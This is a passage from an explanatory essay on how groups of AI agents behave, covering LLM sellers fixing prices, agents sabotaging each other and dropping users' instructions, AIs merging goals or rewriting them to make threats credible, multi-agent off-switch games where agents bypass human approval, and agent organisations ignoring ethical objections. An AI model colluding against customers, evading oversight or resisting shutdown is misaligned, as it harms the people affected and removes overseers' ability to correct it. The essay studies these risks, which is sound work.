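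In more than half of the Claude runs with group orders, an agent also made at least one unfounded claim about a person. A Claude model judged which claims were unfounded, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against human ones.

### Are the users' goals to blame?

*Worse Together* compares a single agent that knows every user's request and has to serve all of them with separate agents that each know less and serve one person. The difference in their results could therefore come from fragmented information as well as from fragmented goals.

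At the clinic, much of the teams' shortfall against the single agent came from how they received information. GPT-5.6-sol teams fell 36 percentage points behind when the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, but only four points behind when the facts arrived in one call. Opus 5 teams were still 12 points behind with all the facts in one call. Some of them failed to book a patient even though one of their agents had all the information needed.

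The release queue is better evidence that goals matter, because a shared priority order eliminated the gap even though the agents still had separate users. A cleaner test would give separate agents the same partial information and tell half the teams to optimise only for the total.

A single agent isn't always an option, either. It would have to see both haulage companies' costs, which neither company would allow. Strangers who share a public booking system have nobody to appoint a leader. In these cases, the owner of the system can still publish rules about who goes first or make agents read their messages.

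### Sellers that stop competing

In a market, a system's owner may want the agents to compete. Anthropic tested this with a pricing game in which three to eight sellers paid the same wholesale price and each was told to maximise its own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, they began to fix prices almost immediately and explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the sellers matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

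Sellers who compete repeatedly can earn more by all keeping prices high than by undercutting each other. Suppose three sellers buy an item for $10, and each round 100 customers buy one from whoever is cheapest. If all three charge $15, they share a profit of $500, or about $167 each. A seller that charges $14.99 takes every customer and earns $499 that round. But if the others then cut their prices to $10, nobody makes a profit in later rounds. Over ten rounds, the seller that undercut the others earns $499, while holding the price at $15 would have earned each seller about $1,667.

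More generally, suppose there are n sellers, and each values a dollar in the next round at δ dollars now. If the game has no fixed end, holding the high price pays as long as

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Three sellers can sustain price-fixing only if δ is at least 0.67, and eight sellers only if it is at least 0.875. Price-fixing should therefore be harder when there are more sellers or when some of them are impatient.

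*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested these predictions with agents running DeepSeek-R1, an older Chinese model, in a market where a slightly cheaper seller doesn't win every customer. The table gives the average price compared with the competitive level.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient and one impatient | 10% |
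| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Impatience and unequal data weakened price-fixing, as the theory predicts. A difference in model size did not weaken it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. The jump to 36% with three sellers doesn't fit the formula, but prices fell quickly after that. Anthropic's sellers fixed prices in larger groups, perhaps because they ran newer models or because they could see every rival's price in the listings.

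Language models were already fixing prices in 2023. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) mentions an experiment from that year in which prices set by GPT-4 sellers drifted above the competitive level without any communication, and came close to the cartel level once the sellers could talk to each other.

How a company sets up its agent can matter as much as which model it uses. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared two set-ups. In one, agents saw the full history of prices, including their rivals', and set a price each round. They kept prices high when playing against agents like themselves. In the other, agents saw a summary of their own profits and periodically gave a set of probabilities from which a program drew their next prices. These agents moved towards the competitive price. A regulator who looked only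 at the model and its prompt could miss this difference.

High prices in a market of AI agents can come from poor trading as well as from collusion. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) used a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both make offers, and found that language models reached the competitive price less reliably than people do.

### A town where prices hardly moved

In a larger simulation, agents neither fought nor fixed prices. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) placed 100 agents in a model of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 businesses. The agents worked and shopped, and some owned businesses whose prices and wages they could change. Most runs lasted two simulated weeks, and the longest lasted 26.

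When 12 times as many tourists arrived, the businesses' revenue rose 4.6-fold. Wages rose by only 3%, which could easily be chance, and about 0.3% of the 3,981 items on sale changed price. A human owner might have raised prices, or offered higher wages to attract staff. Regmi and colleagues also gave 20 agents 5,000 rupees each. Two weeks later, these agents still had about 97% of the money, whereas people typically spend between a fifth and a half of a windfall.

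Prices in this town stayed the same however many customers came. The records suggest that the owners were mostly inattentive, though the prices alone could be mistaken for a cartel's. In a typical run, only about 18 of the agents' about 28,000 tool calls set a price. The simulation's design also made prices slow to change, and Regmi and colleagues couldn't separate the two causes.

Replacing the model, a version of Qwen, with a small one from OpenAI changed every measured outcome, including how unequal the town was. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect, though that test used only six pairs of runs. The results are therefore better evidence about two small models than about how AI agents in general would run a town.

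### Why colleagues fought and competitors cooperated

The agents rewriting a program fought when they were meant to work together, while the sellers cooperated when they were meant to compete. Both groups were following their instructions, but those instructions gave them different incentives. Only one programming language could be chosen, so success for one agent meant failure for the other two. The sellers could all earn more at once, at the expense of customers who had no say.

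This can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma has nearly the same structure as the pricing game, and its players could also talk to each other, yet they all defected. Perhaps they defected because they expected the game to end soon, and nobody can punish a betrayal after the last round.

The contrast makes it hard to correct both failures by training models to be more cooperative. An agent quick to look for a deal would probably have stopped the sabotage sooner, but it would also make a better member of a cartel. It needs to consider who the deal harms. Users were hurt when the losing agents gave up their instructions, and customers were hurt when the sellers agreed on a price. Instructions can help to some extent. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded when explicitly told to avoid collusion.

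### What the simulations leave out

Real companies deal with each other repeatedly and can sue, but Anthropic notes that its agents had no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to. A programmer whose agent sabotaged a colleague's work would have to explain it, and would probably change the agent's instructions. But reputation can also make price-fixing easier, because when a seller is known for matching every price cut, its rivals have little reason to cut theirs.

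The law would treat the two versions of the pricing game differently. Sellers that agree on minimum prices in a private channel leave a written record of an illegal agreement. Sellers that only read public listings and match them may not have broken any law, although their customers pay just as much. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for this reason. According to Keppo and colleagues, a senior official at the US Department of Justice has warned of cartels that operate without any human involvement. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) cites an experiment in which only strict enforcement curbed price-fixing among agents, so unenforced rules may do little.

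Many of these experiments also used one model for all the agents, and several of the market studies had only two sellers. Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that variety would often weaken price-fixing, because sellers would differ in patience and in what they know. Variety could also make a truce harder to reach. Three Mythos 5 agents nearly always agreed to one, but each was dealing with agents inclined to do the same. Anthropic didn't test a Mythos 5 agent against two Opus 4.6 agents, which might have kept up the sabotage whatever the Mythos 5 agent offered.

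## Could AIs with different goals merge into one?

The parties to a truce remain separate, and any of them can break it. Some writers on AI expect advanced AIs to go further and merge, either by combining their weights or by agreeing to pursue one set of goals. Developers already combine the weights of models. AIs have so far come closest to merging their goals in the contests where losing Mythos 5 agents dropped their users' instructions, so the arguments about merging goals come mostly from economics and decision theory.

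### Adding up what models have learned

Imagine that one of the haulage companies trains one copy of a model on pricing and another on customer complaints. Both copies start from the same base weights, which we can write as θ₀. Training on pricing changes them to θ₁. The difference, τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀, records everything the training changed, and researchers call it a task vector. Training on complaints gives another task vector, τ₂. As *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) showed, adding both to the base weights can produce one model that does both jobs:

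θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂

Each λ sets the weight of its task vector. With λ₁ at 1 and λ₂ at 0, the result is the pricing model. Merged models have sometimes beaten the specialised models at their own tasks.

Subtracting a task vector makes a model worse at that task, so developers can use this to remove an unwanted ability. They can also build a skill by analogy, as *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) describes. For example, a company could estimate a task vector for French complaints by taking the vector for French contracts, adding the one for English complaints and subtracting the one for English contracts.

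Merging goes wrong when two kinds of training change the same weights in incompatible ways. Changes to different weights are both kept when the changes are added together. But if training on pricing raises a weight by 0.3 and training on complaints lowers the same weight by 0.3, the changes cancel, and the merged model may lose part of both skills. Large models have billions of weights, so some overlap between the changes is very likely.

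Researchers score a merged model against the specialised ones. Ideally it would match each of them at its own task, but *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) reports that current ways of combining task vectors still fall short of their potential. Some remedies apply earlier, while the separate models are being trained. In *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025), training for each task changes only a selected part of the weights, which leaves less room for conflict. The tests used image and text models that are very small by current standards, so we can't tell how well this would work for the models that run today's agents.

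Adding task vectors also requires models with the same architecture, because their lists of weights have to line up number by number. The weights of a Claude model and a GPT model presumably don't. Distillation avoids this requirement by using what models write instead of their weights. A developer gives a "teacher" model many prompts, records its answers, and trains a "student" model to reproduce them. The student can learn pricing from one teacher and complaints from another, whatever their architectures. But the student is trained only on answers to those prompts, so if a teacher would behave oddly in a situation the developer never tried, the student may or may not do the same.

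### Whose goals does a merged model serve?

Combining AIs' skills doesn't determine whose goals they pursue. For example, the two haulage companies could pool their models and still instruct their agents to bid against each other.

The result of merging is harder to predict when the goals have been trained into the weights. Suppose each company had trained its model to favour its own drivers. Adding the two task vectors might produce a model that favours both groups of drivers, or neither, or one group on some routes and the other elsewhere. Setting λ to 0.6 for one company wouldn't give it 60% of the influence, because λ multiplies changes to weights, and behaviour needn't change in proportion. Whoever does the merging also chooses each λ, often by looking for the best test scores. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning*, for instance, aims for the highest average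 accuracy across tasks, but a high average on pricing and complaints doesn't show whose drivers get the work.

### A bargain that beats fighting

An early proposal for merging goals began with a comparison to companies. In *trade or merge?*, a mailing-list message, Dai (2008) pointed out that two companies that want to cooperate can either trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, the losses that arise when the people running a company don't fully share its owners' interests.

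Dai thought that two AIs could avoid both kinds of cost by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their goals, then transferring all their information and property to it. They would have to check its goals only once, while building it. Dai suggested that, if this is right, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

Writers on the forum LessWrong use the term "values handshake" for a deal in which AIs with different goals agree to merge into one. The forum's page on *value handshakes* quotes an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which an AI from Earth wants to turn the universe into paperclips and an AI from the Andromeda galaxy wants thumbtacks. Both know that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so they could skip the war and replace themselves with a single AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. This would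 avoid the losses from fighting, the danger that a third party attacks the weakened winner, and whatever a losing superintelligence might do out of desperation.

Suppose the stronger side has a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the resources and leave the rest to the winner. If they fight, the stronger side can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the original total, and the weaker side 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Avoiding the war saves the remaining 0.20. If they split this saving equally, the stronger side gets 0.58 and the weaker side 0.42, so both do better than they would by fighting.

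Alexander's 60–40 division would also leave both sides better off, as would any division that gives the stronger side between 0.48 and 0.68. The sides can therefore agree to make a deal but still disagree about its terms. The rule they choose also affects how they behave beforehand. If they split the saving equally, the weaker side's share rises from 0.42 to 0.48 when a war would destroy 80% of the resources instead of 20%. This gives the weaker side a reason to build more destructive weapons. Dividing in proportion to strength removes that incentive, but it increases the reward for improving one's chance of winning.

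### Harsanyi's theorem

The new AI needs a rule for weighing one side's goals against the other's. The usual starting point is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It is about utilities, numbers for how much someone values each outcome. Expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

Harsanyi assumed that every member of a group prefers whatever has the higher expected utility, and that the group's own preferences work the same way. Everyone uses the same probabilities. If every member is indifferent between two options, the group is too. From these assumptions it follows that, apart from a constant that makes no difference to any choice, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

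U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a geometric argument for this form. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. We can plot the robot's options as points, with Alice's utility first: (30, 0) if she gets the whole cake, (20, 20) if each gets half, and (0, 30) if Bob gets the whole cake.

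The robot can also choose by tossing a coin. A fair toss between giving Alice everything and sharing equally has an expected result of (25, 10), halfway between those two points. Biased coins give the other points on the line between any two options, so the region of possible results has no dents. This means that at any point on its outer edge, we can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it. For example, the line through (30, 0) and (20, 20) is 2U₁ + U₂ = 60. No option gives a higher value of 2U₁ + U₂, so every point on that part of the edge maximises a weighted sum in which Alice counts twice as much as Bob.

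Points on the upper right edge are *Pareto-optimal*, where the robot can't do better for one owner without doing worse for the other. Two AIs designing a successor would want it to be Pareto-optimal, since otherwise they could both gain by changing the design. But Critch (2017) notes in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that a machine that serves one side and ignores the other is also Pareto-optimal. The theorem gives only the form of the rule, so the two AIs would have to bargain over the weights.

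### When the sum gives everything to one side

Imagine that the paperclip and thumbtack AIs have agreed on shares of 0.58 and 0.42, and decide to use those numbers as the weights. Let x be the share of resources that goes to paperclips. If each AI's utility is linear, so that every extra unit is worth as much as the last, the new AI maximises

0.58x + 0.42(1 − x) = 0.42 + 0.16x

This sum is largest when x is 1, so the new AI makes only paperclips, and the thumbtack AI, which expected 0.42, gets nothing. Any unequal weights likewise give all the resources to one goal. With equal weights, the sum is 0.5 however the resources are divided, so the new AI has no reason to prefer any division.

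The result is very different if each AI values extra resources less as it gets more. With logarithmic utilities and weights w and 1 − w, the new AI maximises

w ln x + (1 − w) ln(1 − x)

At the best division, giving a little more to either side would add equally to the sum, so w/x = (1 − w)/(1 − x), which gives x = w. Weights of 0.58 and 0.42 now divide the resources 58–42, as agreed.

Dai noticed the problem a few weeks after proposing mergers. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes one AI that succeeds only if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, and another that needs 60% to become staples. They can't both succeed, but both could fail if they fight. An AI that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even if the difference was slight. If the chances were 81% for paperclips and 80% for staples, it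 would always choose paperclips, so the staple AI would refuse to merge.

Dai concluded that AIs might have to merge into something that is irrational under standard decision theory. A simpler solution is to toss a coin first and then build an AI with only the winner's goal. The chances of success would then be 40.5% and 40%, which may well be better for both than war. The same works for the paperclip and thumbtack AIs if their utilities are linear, because a 58% chance of getting everything is worth as much to them as a guaranteed 58% share. But the loser gets nothing and will want to back out as soon as it sees the result, so both sides have to be bound to the outcome before the toss.

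### When the two sides expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem assumes shared probabilities, but AIs with different training could easily disagree about probabilities. In another of Dai's examples, two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. Trying a combination costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 units and the best other use of $1 at 2 units. Each is 90% sure of a different combination. Separately, each would try its own guess, which it values at 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance and value it at 1.35 units. Since that is less than 2, it would leave the safe alone. Both AIs would foresee this and refuse to merge.

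Critch and Russell propose keeping the beliefs separate. Suppose Alice is 90% sure that a cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, and each gets a utility of 20 from half the cake and 30 from all of it. If they agree that Alice gets all of a red cake and Bob gets all of a green one, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to sharing. But no robot that puts fixed weights on their utilities can carry it out. Such a robot gives Alice the whole cake, whatever its colour, if her weight is above two-thirds, gives it to Bob if her weight is below one-third, and cuts it in half if her weight is in between.

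A Pareto-optimal robot has to change the weights as it learns. Critch and Russell proved that it must multiply each owner's weight by the probability that the owner gave to what the robot has observed. If p₁ and p₂ are those probabilities, the first owner's share of the total weight becomes

w₁p₁ / (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂)

When Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red, Alice's weight rises to 0.9, which is above two-thirds, so the robot gives her the whole cake. If each had been only 60% sure, the weights would have moved to 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would have shared the cake. Both would have wanted that too, because the bet would have been worth only 18 to each.

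The same rule could govern a merged AI. Suppose two AIs merge with equal weights, and one had assigned a probability of 0.8 to an event that then occurs, while the other had assigned 0.2. Their weights become 0.8 and 0.2. If their utilities are logarithmic, the merged AI now devotes 80% of its resources to the better predictor's goals. Two more such results would raise that predictor's weight above 98%.

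Each AI agrees to this because it expects to gain influence. If one gives an event a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2, each expects its own weight to average 0.68 after they find out, although the two weights must add up to 1. Critch compares the process to settling a bet. The AI that predicts better gains more influence over the machine's goals, even though being right about the colour of a cake doesn't make its own goals any better.

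The result depends on both sides knowing each other's beliefs and still disagreeing. Real parties often disagree because one has seen something the other hasn't. In that case, Critch points out, Alice should want to learn what Bob knows, and might give up some of her weight in exchange. Critch and Russell also say that such contracts could help negotiations if the parties still uphold them once the bets are settled. An AI whose weight has fallen to 2% has little reason to uphold the contract, unless it has already handed over everything it could use to fight.

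### Can either side check what it is merging into?

Dai's proposal depends on two AIs being able to check the new AI that replaces them. The two would agree on a design, build it where both could watch, transfer their property to it and shut down. Dai thought it would be much easier to verify an AI under construction than to prove what code an existing AI was running. The two AIs could also design the new one to act entirely for one side if the other failed to hand over its share, which would remove much of the temptation to cheat.

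This was a reasonable picture in 2008, when people often imagined an advanced AI as a program with its goals written in the code. Developers now train models, and they can't read the resulting goals from the weights, even when they can inspect every step of training. Two AIs building a successor would have the same problem, and each would also worry that the other had chosen training data that favoured its own goals.

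*why should we expect ais to coordinate well* presses this objection. It argues that if AIs have no explicit utility functions, saying they could merge them is not much better than saying humans could. AIs reading each other's code would be like two people trying to build trust from each other's brain scans. One reply is that AIs don't need to write their goals as a formula. They could negotiate a compromise and train a successor to follow it, much as a developer now trains a model to follow a written set of principles. This answers the point about utility functions, but the two AIs would still have to test whether the training had worked.

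*Proof of Collusion* presents trust between AIs as more achievable, but also riskier because of what they might do with it. It draws on a branch of game theory in which programs can read each other's code. In a prisoner's dilemma, each program can cooperate if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, makes it possible for both programs to find such a proof, even though the reasoning looks circular. This argument also covers AIs with different designs and goals, unlike the argument that identical copies will make the same choice. The paper suggests that future AIs could combine this approach with cryptographic proofs, which can confirm a fact about a program without revealing the program, and with formal verification of neural networks.

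AIs have become very good at proving theorems, so the harder part may be finding the right thing to prove. "This program ran on these weights" is a precise statement, but "this model will divide the galaxy 58–42 and never change its mind" isn't precise until somebody can define it in terms of the weights. A proof about one set of weights also wouldn't rule out a hidden copy of the old AI on another computer, like the copies that Agent-4 hides in the second scenario from the AI Futures Project.

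When there are many AIs, the others could help enforce a merger between any two of them. But Dai noted that if AIs can't build a joint successor and have to rewrite themselves instead, merging might stop when only two groups are left, because there would be no trusted third party to enforce the last merger.

### Rewriting goals before the talks

An AI that expects to merge has a reason to change its goals first. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an AI might rewrite its own utility function to make its promises and threats believable. (The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.) They expect this mostly when the change would better serve the AI's old goals, the AI cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe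 its goals.

In the war example, the stronger side could rewrite itself to prefer fighting to any share below 0.65. The weaker side would then accept 0.35, because it expects only 0.32 from a war. The weaker side could do the same by refusing anything below 0.50, because the stronger side would rather have 0.50 than the 0.48 it expects from a war. If both rewrite themselves this way before they meet, their demands add up to 1.15, and they fight a war that neither originally wanted.

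Better verification doesn't solve this problem. The trick works only if the other side can see that the change is real, so the tools that make a merger trustworthy also make a threat credible. The two AIs could agree to bargain from their original goals, but they would need reliable records of those goals. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip AI that changes its goals to win people's trust, and later searches its own code for a hidden device that would change them back. It can't rule one out, because its earlier self might have given it false memories.

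Even without rewriting anything, a party can lie. Critch notes that Alice might exaggerate how well she would do without a deal, to get a higher weight, or misreport her beliefs. Economists have studied rules under which each party does best by being honest, but Critch's theorem doesn't include one.

Miller and colleagues also describe how AIs' goals could merge without any agreement. An AI far stronger than all others can keep its original goals, while one with a few strong rivals will probably modify its goals somewhat. When thousands of equally strong AIs compete so hard that a small disadvantage is fatal, each keeps replacing some of its goals with ones that make others treat it better. Eventually they all want nearly the same thing, which is mostly to survive among the others. This convergence seems much less likely while people choose which models to run and retrain them every few months.

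### What if one side is gaining strength?

When power is shifting, a merger has one clear advantage over a treaty, because the stronger side can't renegotiate it later. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the resources, and the stronger side has a 60% chance of winning today and a 90% chance next year. A treaty might divide the resources 58–42 now, but next year the stronger side could threaten war and demand new terms. It could then expect 72% of the original resources from fighting, and the weaker side 8%. If they avoided war and split the 20% saved equally, the weaker side would get only 18%. It can expect 32% from a war today, so it may attack at once, even though a lasting treaty would be better for both.

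If the two AIs merge today, there will be no stronger side next year to reopen the deal. The weaker side keeps its 0.42, and the stronger side gets 0.58 instead of the 0.48 it could expect from an immediate war. The merger fails if the weaker side can't credibly threaten to attack now, because the stronger side can then wait until its position improves.

### Owners who forbid a merger

Today's AIs don't own anything they could hand to a successor, and a company that found its agent negotiating a merger with a rival's agent would shut it down. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* treats this barrier to merging as a safety problem. A *corrigible* AI lets the people entitled to control it correct it or shut it down. It seemingly couldn't merge with an AI that isn't corrigible, or that answers to different people, because its owners would lose the power to stop or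 change the merged AI. If merging is a big advantage, AIs that accept human control will be at a disadvantage against AIs that don't.

Robin Hanson had argued that people could live comfortably among far more capable machines if the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect human property. But the essay concludes that AIs that can merge would need no laws between them, so they would have no reason of their own to keep the laws that people rely on.

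However, owners can arrange a merger themselves. Critch and Russell give the examples of nations that might share one powerful AI instead of racing to build two, and companies that might share a security system. In such a deal, the weights apply to the owners' goals, and the owners can specify in the contract who may shut the system down. The two haulage companies could merge their agents now if both boards agreed. This keeps people in charge of the decision, but if either owner can shut down the joint system, each can always threaten the other with doing so.

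The worry about law also assumes that AIs will become able to merge before people have time to respond. But their ability to make and verify deals could improve gradually, so that small, visible mergers happen long before any that could displace a legal system.

### Would a treaty do as well?

Alexander compares a merger with a treaty that gives each AI half the universe. A merged AI could put each resource to its best use. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and the other wants thumbtacks. They have 100 units of iron, each good for three paperclips or one thumbtack, and 100 units of brass, each good for one paperclip or three thumbtacks. If each AI takes half of each metal, they make 200 paperclips and 200 thumbtacks. A merged AI would make 300 of each. But the two AIs could do just as well under the treaty if the paperclip maker swapped its 50 units of brass for the other's 50 units of iron,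 so in this example merging saves only the trouble of arranging the trade.

Alexander also argues that a merged AI would present a united front to a third party. An alliance can do this too, as long as its members trust each other. If they can verify the goals of a jointly built successor, they can probably also verify that each will keep its promise to fight together. A treaty can also begin with small exchanges, so that a broken promise does little harm, whereas a merger is hard to reverse once both sides have handed over their property and shut down.

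Merging is still attractive where separate parties would have to monitor each other forever, or where power is shifting too fast for any treaty to last. But Dai's claim that merging avoids lasting agency costs now looks doubtful. Dai compared the merged AI to a company whose managers fully share its owners' goals. In practice, a large AI system runs as thousands of instances, and even instances of one model have sabotaged each other when their instructions differed. Even if two AIs merged their goals perfectly, they would still have to pass the new goals on to every agent working for them and keep checking that each agent followed those goals.

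## If each agent is safe, is the group safe?

Even if every agent passed such a check, the group could still be unsafe, because stopping one agent doesn't necessarily stop the work it was doing.

Suppose one of the haulage companies has a sales agent that emails discounts to customers, a scheduler that reassigns unfinished tasks, and an assistant that does whatever the scheduler gives it. A manager notices that the discounts are far too large and tells the sales agent to stop. It stops immediately and marks its task as unfinished. The scheduler then passes the task to the assistant, which sends the remaining emails with the wrong discounts, even though every agent has obeyed every order it received.

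The manager wanted to stop a task but could only stop an agent. The company could fix this by attaching the stop order to the task, so that no agent can pick the task up again. Sending the order to every agent is less reliable. If each agent independently has a 99% chance of receiving and following it, ten agents will all stop about 90% of the time. A thousand agents will all stop about once in 23,000 attempts, and on average ten of them will carry on.

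Nate Soares and colleagues saw a related problem in 2015, when they introduced the idea of a corrigible AI, one that accepts correction and shutdown. They required that such an AI not create incorrigible subagents. Otherwise it could start a copy that resists shutdown, then let people switch off the original.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends a mathematical guarantee of corrigibility to agents that start other agents. Its design gives an agent five separate goals in strict order of priority, with deference to people first and the task last. But a rule about subagents wouldn't have helped the haulage company, because the sales agent didn't create the assistant, and the assistant would have stopped if anyone had told it to.

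### Two agents that would each wait if alone

In the haulage example, the order went to the wrong place. Agents can also have a reason not to ask for orders, even when each would ask if it were acting alone.

The usual model of a single agent comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017). An agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide. If an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10, acting immediately is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6 if the person always allows good actions and blocks bad ones. The agent defers because it is uncertain and the person knows more. If the person decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the agent stops deferring once e is above 0.4. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* adds that the argument depends on the game being played only once and on the agent losing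 nothing by consulting the person.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) put two such agents together in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*. In their main example, each agent controls one of a firm's advertising campaigns and can launch it without asking, wait for the marketing manager to decide, or scrap it. Each expects its own campaign to make 0.48 units of profit and the other's to lose 0.48, but is quite unsure of both figures. If both campaigns run, they split one budget 40–60. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes chooses badly, and would approve a campaign worth one unit only about 73% of the time.

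The table shows what each agent expects, with Agent 1's figure first.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other campaign is scrapped, each agent prefers waiting (0.49) to launching (0.48), so each is corrigible on its own. But if both are waiting, Agent 1 does slightly better by launching (0.41) than by continuing to wait (0.39). Agent 2 then prefers launching too, and once it has launched, Agent 1 has no reason to go back to waiting. The only stable outcome is that both launch without asking, although each would expect more if both waited. An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

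The shared budget causes the trouble. If the campaigns had separate budgets, the firm's profit would be the sum of the profits from each campaign. Agent 2's choice would then add the same amount to each of Agent 1's options, so it couldn't change which one was best. Agrawal and colleagues use this to prove that when the effects of actions simply add up, any number of individually corrigible agents form a corrigible group.

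When effects don't add up, an agent has to consider what its action changes, given what the other agent does. Let u₁ and u₂ be the profits from running each campaign alone. If Agent 2 has launched, Agent 1's launch changes the firm's profit by

z = (0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂) − u₂ = 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂

Agrawal and colleagues prove that, for bell-shaped beliefs, the agent will wait only if

|average of z| ≤ (variance of z) / 2β

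where β measures how erratic the manager is, and is 1 here. For Agent 1 alone, the average is 0.48 and the limit is 0.5, so it waits. With Agent 2's campaign running, the average falls to 0.38, but the limit falls to 0.16, so it launches. Splitting the budget reduces the agent's uncertainty much more than its expected gain, and uncertainty was its reason to ask.

Several of the choices in this example depend on differences of only 0.01 or 0.02, but Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with many other ways of combining the agents' effects. The failure does depend on the manager making mistakes, because neither agent could lose by waiting if the manager always chose the best option.

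An earlier version of *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* includes an example that doesn't depend on the overseer making mistakes. Two countries' AIs detect a cyber threat. Each AI gets 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting is stable, but so is both acting, because an AI that expects the other to act does better by acting too. Reassuring each AI that the other will wait might be enough to get both to wait. In the advertising example, a promise to wait would have to be binding, because Agent 1 would gain by breaking it.

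The model has only two agents, which choose at the same time, can't communicate and never revise their beliefs. Real agents often talk to each other, which could help them agree to wait or help them avoid the overseer together. The results of such games are also hard to guess. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) found cases in an earlier two-agent model where an agent became more willing to accept supervision as the human became less rational.

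### Consultants who stop emailing the objector

Language models don't calculate like the agents in these games, but groups of them can also behave worse than one would alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single agent and to an organisation of agents running the same model.

Ten of the jobs were consulting requests based on cases in which US regulators had punished a company. One was for advice on how a regional bank could raise its profits. Countrywide Financial had tackled that problem with discriminatory lending, which led to a $355 million settlement. Two more were programming jobs. In one, agents had to build a news recommender for a site where false stories drew the most views. In the other, they had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

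With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations served the client's business goals better than single agents did, but followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude less closely. On the consulting jobs, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of this gap came from single agents refusing the work, but 2.27 points remained after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals. Human raters, who didn't know which proposals came from organisations, also preferred the single agents' ethics.

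Transcripts suggest how this happened. A manager divided the job, and an agent that was asked only for financial projections didn't consider whether the plan was legal or fair. Some agents objected by email, but the others ignored them and left them off later emails. In one run of the news job, an agent designed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced program but approved the strategy anyway.

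A newer model closed most of the gap on two kinds of job. The table shows the difference between an organisation's score and a single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Job | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| News recommender | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |

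Where the ethical gap closed, the organisations' business advantage nearly vanished too, so the Opus 4.1 organisations had probably done well for their clients partly by dropping the ethical constraint. On the news job, single agents and organisations both became more careful by the same amount with Opus 4.5, so the gap stayed. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with two GPT models, but GPT-4.1 scored poorly for ethics even as a single agent, and GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the organisation's procedures. So a group of agents isn't always worse than its members, but we can't tell whether it will be by testing a single agent.

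### How cheating spreads

Shen and colleagues inferred their causes from transcripts. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested one possible cause directly by changing what agents could see of each other's work. The study has 17 experiments, each with a design and analysis fixed in advance. It includes about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once for each round it played.

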